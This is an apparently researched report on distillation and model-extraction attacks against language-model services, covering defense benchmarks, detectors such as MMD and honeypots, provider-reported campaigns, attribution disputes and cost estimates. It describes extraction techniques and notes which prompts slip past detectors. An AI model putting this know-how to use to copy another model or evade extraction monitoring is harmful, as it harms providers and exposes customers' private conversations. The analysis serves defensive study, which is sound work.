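Some defenses alter the target's answers so that a student learns less from them. Liu and colleagues tested three of these with the Qwen models and 1,000 queries. A defense called ADS had the largest effect, lowering the score of QEDKS's student from 63.34% to 59.83%, but SODA's student improved slightly under the same defense. No defense lowered the score of plain imitation by more than 1.1 points, which is less than the gap between the benchmark's two runs of that method.

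Other defenses hide a statistical signal in the answers so that the owner can later show that a student was trained on them. The signals mostly did not appear in the students. One test gave a p-value of about 0.00000003 for the QEDKS student, which looked like overwhelming evidence of training on marked answers, but the value was nearly the same for a student trained on unmarked answers. An owner who relied on this test could have accused someone who never used the marked answers.

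### Recognizing an imitator's prompts

A provider can also look at the prompts, and their source makes a large difference to detection. The benchmark ran three detectors on the queries in batches of 50. MMD and SEAT each flagged all 20 batches of QEDKS's questions, but of the 20 batches of pool prompts, MMD flagged none and SEAT flagged one. PRADA, originally designed for image classifiers, flagged one batch of pool prompts and none of QEDKS's.

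QEDKS's questions share templates and stay close to a few subjects. Most questions in the pool were asked by real people using a chatbot, and they look much like normal traffic. The benchmark provides less evidence about false alarms because it tested each detector on only four normal batches. MMD and SEAT flagged none, and PRADA flagged one.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, describe MMD and test it much more thoroughly. The name stands for maximum mean discrepancy. The detector converts each query into a vector that represents its meaning and compares a whole window of new traffic with past traffic that the provider trusts. With k for the similarity of two queries, from 0 to 1,

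MMD² = (average k within the normal traffic) + (average k within the new traffic) − 2 · (average k between them)

If all three averages are 0.6, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0. If the average similarity of the new queries rises to 0.8 with each other and falls to 0.5 with the normal queries, the result is 0.6 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 0.4. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing samples of normal traffic with each other, so it needs no examples of imitation.

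The tests used windows of 1,500 queries and 14 pairings of imitation prompts with normal traffic. MMD raised a false alarm on 0.3% of normal windows. It flagged every window in which an imitator sent at least a quarter of the queries, 93.7% of windows in which the imitator sent a tenth, and 59.0% of those in which it sent a twentieth.

A rival method based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far queries lie from the center of normal traffic, found 70.5% at one twentieth but flagged 14.2% of normal windows. A provider that checks 1,000 normal windows a day would get 142 false alarms instead of three.

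At the lowest share, the source of the prompts made most of the difference:

| Imitator's prompts, as 5% of the traffic | Windows flagged by MMD |
|---|---|
| Reading questions in a fixed template (Model Leeching) | 100% |
| Random words, average of four tasks | 82.5% |
| Wikipedia sentences chosen for relevance and variety (MeaeQ), average of four tasks | 69.2% |
| Medical questions and follow-ups (QEDKS) | 46.7% |
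| Ordinary Wikipedia text, average of four tasks | 18.0% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the normal traffic differed. For QEDKS, it also consisted of medical questions, so the subject alone could not reveal the imitator. For MeaeQ, it consisted of film reviews, news items or social media posts, while the imitator's queries were sentences from Wikipedia.

MMD needs a lot of traffic. On five of the pairings, at the same 5% share, it flagged 74.4% of windows with 1,500 queries but only 1.2% of windows with 100. The benchmark used batches of only 50, which may partly explain why MMD missed the pool prompts. A short extraction could also end before a provider has a full window. The original LoRD experiment on PIQA used 64 queries, which would fill about 4% of a 1,500-query window.

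The trusted traffic must also be free of imitation queries. When Liu, Guo and Dong mixed them in at a rate of 5%, false alarms rose to 62.7%.

The 0.3% false-alarm rate is probably optimistic for a live service. Liu, Guo and Dong drew the normal test windows from the same datasets as the trusted traffic, but real customers change what they ask. After a large storm, the insurer's agents would suddenly send hundreds of similar questions about roofs, and a detector calibrated in a quiet month might well flag them. Liu, Guo and Dong therefore recommend regular recalibration. An MMD alarm indicates that the traffic has changed, but someone still has to find out why.

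### A honeypot for follow-up questions

Dai and Dong try to waste an imitator's queries instead of blocking them. They use the 1,500 obsolete or marginal items per field described earlier, which are correct but useless, and arrange them so that each leads to three others. The defense scores how suspicious a session looks. Once the score passes a threshold, each answer includes an extra sentence that mentions one of the items. If the imitator asks about that item, the answer mentions more of them.

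The insurer's assistant might end an answer about leaks with a remark on fire marks, the metal plaques that insurers once fixed to houses. A program that follows up on every new term would send queries about fire marks, then about the companies that issued them, and collect nothing about claims. Building the network took about three hours and $5 in model fees per field.

With 500 queries, the defense lowered the student's agreement with the target from 44.0% to 37.8% on average over five tests in medicine, finance and law. How well it worked depended on how the imitator chose its prompts. These are the results on medical exam questions:

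| How the imitator gets its prompts | Queries spent on the honeypot | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Follows up on terms in the target's answers | 75.5% | −7.8 points |
| Picks from a fixed pool by uncertainty | 29.8% | −4.4 points |
| Uses a list fixed in advance | 20.0% | −2.7 points |
| Writes new tasks where the student's training error is high | 15.5% | −2.6 points |
| Writes questions that resemble the exam | 7.7% | −0.9 points |

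The last change is smaller than its standard deviation of 1.1 points, so the defense had no clear effect on ordinary questions.

Even in its best case, the honeypot absorbed three quarters of the student's queries but lowered its agreement with GPT-4.1 by fewer than eight points. Evidently, either about 120 useful queries produced most of the agreement, or the student already agreed with GPT-4.1 on many questions before it sent any. Dai and Dong do not report the untrained student's score, which would settle this. The first possibility would fit the MapSteal results, in which 40 medical pairs produced more than half of the improvement. The defense lowered agreement by 11.3 points at 1,000 queries and by 8.1 at 2,000, as the imitator began to run out of honeypot items.

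The researchers report no false alarms on 8,242 exam questions, but the way the suspicion score is calculated guarantees this result, so it isn't really a finding. A fixed starting value plus the points for a question's wording and length can total at most 0.50, and the threshold is 0.60. The rest has to come from the length of the session, so a question tested on its own can never trigger the defense. The 500 simulated sessions of 50 questions each couldn't trigger it either, because their scores could reach at most 0.57.

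Under the published formula, however, a customer who asks long questions with words like "explain" would pass the threshold after about 70 questions. An insurance agent might ask that many on a busy day and would then see odd remarks about fire marks under each answer. The formula also divides by the imitator's total budget, which a provider can't know.

Some of the reported results don't match the formula. The defense reportedly started at the fifth query, far too early for any session to reach 0.60, and imitators had an average score of 0.86, although the maximum is 0.85. The experiments may have used a different version of the score, so the false-alarm rate of the version that produced the gains is unknown. Dai and Dong note that the score covers only one session at a time, and suggest that providers combine the evidence from all of an account's sessions.

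The honeypot works best against an outsider who has to explore the field through the target's answers. A rival insurer with messages from its own agents doesn't need to explore, and its prompts would also look the most like normal traffic to a detector.

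## What providers have observed on deployed services

In February 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini models. Toner (2026) later cited the report in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Also in February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on answers from its Claude models. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much larger figures and named more companies.

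Anthropic counts exchanges, each of which is one request with its response and roughly corresponds to a query. The daily averages below assume that each campaign ran for the whole period.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | over 150,000 | not given |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | over 3.4 million | not given |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | over 13 million | not given |
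| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |

In June, Anthropic had reportedly attributed only 28.8 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba. The two counts don't necessarily conflict, because the later one runs through July and the traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Investigators may also have linked more accounts to the company after June.

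The smallest of these campaigns are about as large as published experiments. Muennighoff and colleagues queried their target on 59,029 questions, and Birch and colleagues sent ChatGPT roughly 100,000. Alibaba's count is more than 30 times the 4.5 million sentences that Wallace and colleagues sent to commercial translation services.

But the number of answers that ended up in a training set could be much smaller than these counts of exchanges suggest. In a coding session, the user's software calls the model again after each step, so one task can take dozens of exchanges. Some exchanges also had purposes other than collecting training answers. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges during ten days in June to Zhipu, most of which were used to clean up text that Zhipu had already collected. Another company sent over 12,000 trial requests before starting a larger campaign, and most of them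 failed.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes a smaller campaign that targeted protected reasoning, the model's internal working, which the service withholds from the final answer. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. The number of users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when the company stopped the campaign. An average of four prompts per user over two days is less than many ordinary customers send, so a provider that checked only how much each account was used would have missed this campaign.

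In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They said the skills sought included legal work and question answering for DeepSeek, and software engineering and customer service dialogue for Alibaba. Although these skills are specialties, the targeted models were general ones.

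### What the prompts looked like

Many of the prompts were variations on a template. In an example that Anthropic says resembles prompts it saw repeatedly, the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any customer might send such a prompt once, but Anthropic received variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

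A template like this makes p in the coverage formula high, but it would reveal a rule such as the 30-day limit only if the reporting date varied between prompts.

Other prompts asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used the grades for reinforcement learning, in which the student writes its own answers and learns to favor the ones that get high grades. The imitator collects the target's judgments instead of text to copy. Zhipu and Xiaomi also had Claude judge answers, according to the September report. Grading could expose a specialized model too. If the insurer's assistant will say whether a proposed claim decision is correct, an imitator can learn the company's rules from those verdicts without asking it to decide a claim.

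DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. *The Distillation Game* showed that reasoning is valuable training material.

Anthropic reports that Zhipu's researchers took some of their material from public databases of software vulnerabilities, which they turned into security challenges and sent to another American company's leading model. They then used Claude mainly to grade that model's responses. The imitator can check answers to these challenges, as it can with exam questions.

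The September report also confirms that some companies used their own customers' conversations as prompts. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed Claude conversations between users and their own models, according to Anthropic, and used its responses as training data. They did this in two ways:

- **Replaying saved conversations.** Xiaomi's users received answers from Xiaomi's own MiMo models. The company saved the sessions and later sent them through Claude. Most of this traffic began as a free trial of a new MiMo model was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial partly to collect developers' sessions.
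- **Forwarding live requests.** Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customers' requests to Claude without telling them. Moonshot showed customers Claude's answers as if they came from its own Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests.

Customer conversations avoid several problems described earlier with generated prompts and exam questions. They also resemble the prompts a student will answer once it replaces the old model.

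Much of the harm falls on the customers. The conversations contained names, email addresses, company data and, in some cases, working passwords or other credentials. Anthropic considers the practice likely inconsistent with privacy laws and with the companies' own terms of service. A company that buys an AI service faces the risk that its employees' prompts could end up in someone else's campaign, which is separate from the risk of having its own model imitated.

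An imitator can obtain answers without querying the target. According to the same report, SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, paid data vendors for transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. This resembles Vicuna's use of ShareGPT, except that these Claude users had not chosen to publish their conversations.

Providers have reported little about active selection, but imitators may still be using it. The student and the selection rule stay on the imitator's computers, which the provider has no access to. Providers can see when an imitator changes targets. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

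These descriptions probably overrepresent crude prompts. Repetitive templates are easier to recognize than real customers' questions, as the experimental detectors also showed, so providers are more likely to find campaigns that use such templates. The share of all campaigns that use ordinary-looking prompts could be much higher than the share in the published cases.

### Defenses now in use

Anthropic uses classifiers to recognize extraction attempts, links suspicious accounts to the organization behind them, and asks some customers to verify their identity. It also returns only a summary of Claude's reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. According to an Anthropic support page, encrypted reasoning from its newest models works only for the account that created it or for linked accounts. If a customer sends reasoning created by an unlinked account, the service ignores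 it, and the next response may be slower and use more tokens.

On October 12, 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence suggesting that new methods had reduced the data harvested by imitators by about 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the more specific claim that imitators now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is also a reduction of 90% to 99%.

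Even a reduction of this size could leave an imitator with a lot of data. If the same reduction applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 million and 15 million would remain, which is more than the 1.2 million examples in Guha and colleagues' largest training set. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic measured reasoning tokens rather than exchanges, and a student model that gets the answers without the reasoning may learn much less.

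It is also hard to tell how much of the reduction is real, because Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. If some imitators stopped and others switched to prompts the company doesn't recognize, both would lower the count. The claim would be stronger if someone outside the company had tested the defenses with campaigns Anthropic didn't know about.

The classifiers have a false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). If this is the share of legitimate requests that the classifiers flag, a million such requests would produce up to 1,000 false alarms. If one request in 1,000 were an extraction attempt and the classifiers caught every attempt, about half of the flagged requests could be legitimate. Radar Digital adds that the service can block a legitimate request, return no response, and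 still charge the customer.

OpenAI published its own results on November 20 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. In an internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. The attackers were six AI models, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The test shows that the newer model resists the attacks OpenAI tried, but imitators may think of others. OpenAI also bans thousands of accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others.

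O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them. The first sign that an AI agent is going wrong is often in its reasoning, so hiding the reasoning can mean that mistakes are discovered later.

The three US agencies also recommend subtly altering the responses sent to suspected imitators. The evidence that this works is weak so far. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, none of the three defenses that altered answers did much against plain imitation. Altering answers also risks giving bad ones to legitimate customers whom the provider wrongly suspects.

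Most of the progress that Anthropic and OpenAI report concerns hidden reasoning, which limits its value for a specialized service. Hiding the reasoning of the insurer's assistant would make it harder to copy how the assistant works through a complicated claim, but its answer would still reveal the 30-day limit because the agent needs to know it.

### Disputed attribution

Providers also named those they held responsible, but outsiders can check little of their evidence. Anthropic attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, based on internet addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched metadata from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and found that the timing of MiniMax's campaign fit the company's public product plans. These details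 give the accusations some support, but Anthropic published descriptions of the evidence rather than the data.

OpenAI blamed people working on behalf of Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the July activity, but acknowledged that the rest might be unrelated. Johnson notes that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more "for security reasons".

Imitators often reach a service through intermediaries that also carry other customers' traffic, which makes it harder to assign each exchange to the right company. Some of the accounts Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Assigning exchanges to the wrong company would affect the counts for each company more than the total.

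The government advisory contains mistakes or at least unclear dates. NSA, CISA and FBI write that DeepSeek used American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. R1 came out in January 2025, months before either model existed. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but both American models came out after mid-2025. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to download. These problems don't disprove the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for details.

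The advisory and Anthropic's report also differ on Moonshot. The agencies state that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Anthropic mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, and the attempt on Fable that it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up.

These documents contain less from the accused companies than from their accusers. DeepSeek answered an earlier accusation about OpenAI's models in exchanges with referees for its 2025 paper in *Nature*. Its researchers denied that R1 had learned from copied OpenAI reasoning, but acknowledged that the web text used to train its base model contained AI-generated material. That answer doesn't address the 2026 accusations about Claude. CyberScoop, which published Johnson's article, had asked Moonshot for comment on OpenAI's claims.

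The accusers also compete with the companies they name, and Anthropic used its February post to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. These interests are a reason to want independent confirmation of the counts, though they don't make the counts false.

Whether the conduct was theft is a separate dispute. Legal researchers at LawAI think a trade secret claim over distillation would very likely fail under current US law. They also argue that if every breach of a provider's terms counted as theft, the concept would have no limit. They think the more serious legal question is whether the imitators used false identities or got around access restrictions.

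### How much did the students gain?

The NSA, CISA and the FBI make the strongest claim about distillation's importance, calling it "the critical core" of the six companies' model development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Just Security quotes a more modest claim by Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, that distillation is "part of the reason" for the rapid progress of Chinese models.

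*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, is more skeptical about what the volumes show. It estimates that the February campaigns produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 per exchange, but calls quantity a crude measure of impact.

Lambert's objection is convincing. A large number of queries reflects how much an imitator wanted the answers and how many it had the means to collect. It doesn't show how much the student improved, or whether a tenth of the queries would have worked as well. In the earlier experiments, some students improved a lot after training on a thousand examples, while others didn't improve after training on millions of tokens of broad conversation.

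The accused companies could measure the gain by training the same student without the target's answers, but providers normally see only the queries. Anthropic reports that distillation in its own research significantly improved students' coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The September report omits the size of the improvement and the number of exchanges, so this result can't be compared with the published experiments.

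Anthropic found that distillation from a frontier model can help a student model gain dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. This fits the idea that a student learns general reasoning from one field and uses it in another.

OpenAI's November post describes a rare controlled comparison in which students started from the same base model and trained on coding and defensive security tasks, using either the target's exact reasoning or the summaries and final answers that customers see. Those trained on the exact reasoning generally scored higher on security tests, according to O’Shei and 凤凰网. The comparison supports OpenAI's decision to hide the reasoning, but it doesn't show how much either group gained over the base model.

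The released models are also weak evidence of how much distillation helps. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports Anthropic's warning that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivals Claude Mythos at hacking. Yet Anthropic has observed no distillation attempts against Mythos, and Zhipu turned to the older Opus 4.6 after giving up on Fable. The other American model that Zhipu queried may have contributed a great deal, but so may Zhipu's own research, and the final score can't show how much each one helped.

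The named campaigns all targeted general models, because the imitators wanted broad abilities such as coding, reasoning and tool use. Their query volumes are therefore a poor guide to how many queries a narrow specialist can safely answer. An imitator who knows what to ask about can find the 30-day limit with nine questions, so an insurer that investigated only after millions of suspicious requests would be far too late to protect it.

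## What the reported dollar figures include

Published costs for imitating a language model range from under a dollar to $1,300. Some cover only the fees for querying the target model, and others cover only the final training run. None of the amounts below includes labor.

| Build | Year | Queries | Pairs used | Dollars | What the dollars cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 2023 | at least 2,600 requests | 52,000 | under $500, plus under $100 | Prompts and answers, plus one training run |
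| Vicuna 13B | 2023 | none | about 70,000 conversations | $300 | Training only |
| GPT4All | 2023 | about 1 million | 437,605 | $500, plus $800 | All queries, plus training with failed runs |
| Model Leeching | 2023 | about 100,000 | 76,130 | $50 | Queries, including failed ones |
| Lion | 2023 | about 450,000 requests | 70,000 | nearly $900 | Answers, scoring and new prompts |
| s1 | 2025 | 59,029 | 1,000 | about $20 | Final training run only |
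| Meditron copy | 2025 | 48,000 | 25,000 | about $12 | Unclear |
| MapSteal, medicine | 2026 | 500 | 495 | $5.10 | Queries only |
| QEDKS, medicine | 2026 | not given | 500 | $1.31 | Queries only |
| EvoKD, medicine | 2026 | not given | 504 | at least $0.70 | Queries only |

The s1 figure is the easiest to misread. SiliconANGLE's *New LLM developed for under $50 outperforms OpenAI’s o1-preview* (2025) reports Niklas Muennighoff's estimate that the model took about $20 worth of hardware. That estimate is consistent with the final training run, which used 16 H100 GPUs for 26 minutes, or about seven GPU-hours at just under $3 each. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) similarly puts the fine-tuning at a few tens of dollars.

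The $20 doesn't include the cost of having Gemini answer 59,029 questions or the fees for Claude's grading. Muennighoff and colleagues lost about 4,900 of those questions to API errors. Google may not have charged for the Gemini model because it was experimental, but an imitator can't count on free access.

Even the price of training alone depends on how the builders rented their hardware. LMSYS cut the cost of training Vicuna 13B from around $1,000 to $300, mainly by using spot instances, which are spare cloud machines that the provider can take back at short notice.

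The price per answer varies too. The Alpaca and GPT4All projects each spent about $500 on OpenAI's fees in early 2023, but Alpaca got 52,000 prompt-answer pairs while GPT4All got about a million answers. The two projects queried different models, and Alpaca's also had to write the prompts.

Birch and colleagues compared their $50 with the $3,600 they estimated a commercial labeling service would charge for the same 100,000 examples. The comparison is fair for someone who needs new labels, but these questions already had free public labels.

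### A formula for the full cost

A more complete estimate adds up the queries, the training and the waste:

C = Q × (t_in × p_in + t_out × p_out) + T + X

Q is the number of queries whose answers the imitator uses. The average query has t_in input tokens and t_out output tokens, priced at p_in and p_out per token. T is the cost of the final training run, and X is the cost of discarded attempts, such as failed requests, rejected answers and abandoned training runs.

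GPT4All shows how large X can be. Its builders used fewer than half of their million answers. At the average price, the used answers cost about $220 and the rest about $280. They also spent $800 on GPUs, although the released model could be trained for $100, a difference of $700. So X was roughly $280 + $700 = $980, or three quarters of the $1,300 total. This is a slight overestimate, because many of the rejected answers were only one word long and probably cost less than average, and some of the GPU money paid for useful development work.

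### Three prices for about 500 pairs

Li and colleagues published enough detail to work out the query fees for three methods, all using GPT-4.1 at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. MapSteal's medical run used 1.279 million input tokens and 0.318 million output tokens:

1.279 × $2 + 0.318 × $8 ≈ $5.10

Input and output each account for about half of the reported cost. The researchers reconstructed these amounts from usage records, not invoices, and left out the cost of preparing the starting questions.

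QEDKS cost $1.31 and EvoKD cost at least $0.70 for about the same number of pairs. The EvoKD figure is a minimum because some of its logs contain fewer calls than planned. MapSteal's cost includes its longer requests and the follow-up questions proposed in each reply, which the student never trains on.

The cost also depends on the number of starting questions. MapSteal's 460 new medical queries cost $4.84 with 35 starting questions and $5.98, or 24% more, with only one, partly because the longer chains of follow-up questions required more input. The subject also affected the cost. In cybersecurity, QEDKS's fee fell to $0.92, while MapSteal's was $4.89.

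QEDKS and EvoKD run the student while collecting answers, which occupies a GPU. Counting only the target's fees leaves out that GPU time and makes MapSteal look expensive by comparison. The next table adds GPU time at an assumed $2 per hour, with hours averaged over both fields and all three student sizes.

| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Query fee | GPU hours per run | Fee plus GPU time |
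|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapSteal | 1,278,600 | 318,300 | $5.10 | 0.35 | $5.80 |
| QEDKS | 439,800 | 53,900 | $1.31 | 2.4 | $6.04 |
| EvoKD | 132,300 | 54,800 | at least $0.70 | 3.0 | at least $6.70 |

The large differences in price almost disappear, and the order reverses. At $1.50 per GPU hour, QEDKS would be the cheapest of the three, so the ranking depends on the assumed GPU price. The GPU may also spend much of its time waiting for the target, and a better-organized program could avoid that wait.

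Whether to count GPU time depends on the purpose of the estimate. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) counts only queries to the target and the number of distinct prompts, and treats filtering and student training as free. This approach makes sense for comparing defenses, because a provider can limit queries but can't control what an imitator does on its own computers. The approach is less suitable for estimating what imitation costs.

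Similar queries can also differ in price because providers bill for hidden reasoning as output. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) studies how answers reveal information from a model's context. In its tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced about eight reasoning tokens for every visible one, while Claude Opus 4.6 produced none. Gemini was by far the most expensive model to query, despite its mid-range list price.

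*SNAPRAG* (2026) studies a different attack from imitation, copying documents from a system that looks them up before answering. It measures the cost of recovering half of the documents, including unsuccessful queries, which is a better basis for comparison than the number of queries. In some cases its method sent fewer queries than a rival but cost slightly more in fees to the target, because the answers were longer. For imitation, the equivalent would be the cost of reaching a given accuracy or fidelity, which the published builds rarely report.

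### The price of 50,000 queries

The estimates below use the same rates of $2 and $8 per million tokens, which Li and colleagues recorded in 2026 for one general model. A service that charges three times as much would triple every total. The estimates assume no discounts for repeated input or for batches of requests that can wait.

The Meditron experiment gives a rough length for short answers. Jahan and Sun report 27.83 million tokens, or about 580 per query if that total covers all 48,000 queries. They don't say how many of the tokens were input, so the first row assumes 200 input and 380 output tokens per query.

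The second row adds hidden reasoning at Gemini's eight-to-one ratio. The third row assumes 7,320 reasoning tokens before the same 380-token answer. The 7,320 figure is a guess at how long a target might reason about a hard problem, based on the s1 student's average on competition mathematics at its longest setting.

The last two rows describe an agent, which works on a task by calling the model repeatedly. They are calculated for an assumed task that takes 20 calls and starts with a 2,000-token prompt. Each call adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript, half of them written by the model, and the next call sends the whole transcript again.

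| What a query contains | Input tokens | Output tokens | 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short answer | 200 | 380 | $172 |
| A short answer with hidden reasoning | 200 | 3,420 | $1,388 |
| A long chain of reasoning | 200 | 7,700 | $3,100 |
| One call by an agent | 11,500 on average | 500 | $1,350 |
| A complete agent task | 230,000 | 10,000 | $27,000 |

The total in the first row depends on the assumed split between input and output. It would be $58 if all 580 tokens were input and $232 if all were output. The definition of a query matters more for agents, since counting complete tasks instead of calls raises the price 20-fold. Most of that money goes to resending the same transcript.

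Training costs less than the queries in both main cases. Jahan and Sun trained an adapter on 25,000 pairs in 16 GPU-hours. At the same rate, 50,000 pairs would take about 32 hours, or $64 at $2 per hour, bringing the total with queries to about $236. For long reasoning, Muennighoff and colleagues needed 394 H100 hours to train a larger student on their full pool. At the same rate, 50,000 answers would take about 334 hours, or roughly $1,000 at $3 per hour, bringing the total with queries to about $4,100.

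Those totals apply only if every answer is usable. If one in six fails, as in Model Leeching, the imitator has to send 60,000 queries to get 50,000 pairs. If the provider charges for the failures too, the query fees rise to $206 for short answers and $3,720 for long reasoning.

These prices apply only if the target's owner charges by the token. The insurer might instead charge a monthly fee for each user, or let only its own agents log in. In either case, there would be no price per query, and getting an account could be much harder than paying for the answers.

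### Why the observed campaigns have no price

This method can't produce a useful estimate for any of the campaigns that providers have described. Anthropic published the number of exchanges for each company but not the number of tokens. In the table above, the price of a single call varies 18-fold, and real exchanges may vary more.

The US agencies mention billions of tokens but don't break them down by company. The Interconnects newsletter estimates a total for the February campaigns, but this is an outsider's figure that combines three companies and doesn't separate input from output tokens, whose prices differ fourfold at the rates used here. What the imitators paid is also unknown. Some bought access through intermediaries, whose prices may have been well below or above the official ones.

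### Costs outside the totals

The largest omitted cost is training the public base model. LMSYS lists 135,000 GPU-hours for LLaMA 13B, while training Vicuna took eight GPUs about a day, or about 192 GPU-hours. At Vicuna's rate of about $1.56 per GPU-hour, training the base model would have cost around $211,000, about 700 times as much as training Vicuna. That estimate excludes Meta's staff, data and failed experiments.

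The $300 leaves out the cost of training the base model, so building such a model from scratch would cost far more. The omission doesn't affect a comparison between an imitator and the company it copies, because both can download the base model for free. The imitator's total should be compared with what the company spent on the rest of the work, such as collecting claims decisions, having experts check them and training the adapter.

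Staff time can easily exceed the other costs. GPT4All's builders reported about four days of work. For one person working eight hours a day at $100 per hour, that would cost $3,200, more than twice what they spent on queries and GPUs. Imitating a specialized model may also require someone who knows the field well enough to think of cases such as a leak reported on day 31.

Evaluation costs money too. In the MapSteal experiments, testing the students took 7.3 GPU-hours, more than the 6.3 for training them. For s1, the comparison run on the full pool would have cost about $1,200 at $3 per hour, roughly 60 times the advertised training cost. Someone who follows a published recipe can skip much of this work. But no public test covers a company's private rules, so the imitator has to set aside some of the target's answers for testing.

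Legal exposure is the hardest cost to estimate. Alpaca was subject to both OpenAI's terms and LLaMA's non-commercial license, so Taori and colleagues could not sell the research model they had spent $600 on. LMSYS restricted Vicuna's demo to non-commercial use for similar reasons and cited ShareGPT's privacy practices. Li and colleagues warn that API terms, licenses and intellectual property law may restrict the use of a target model's answers.

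The reported costs of these builds don't include that risk, which depends on who the imitator is. Jahan and Sun copied a model with public weights, so they probably faced little risk. A rival insurer that broke a contract to copy the claims assistant could lose its access and face a lawsuit. Its lawyers' fees alone would probably exceed the combined cost of all ten builds in the first table.
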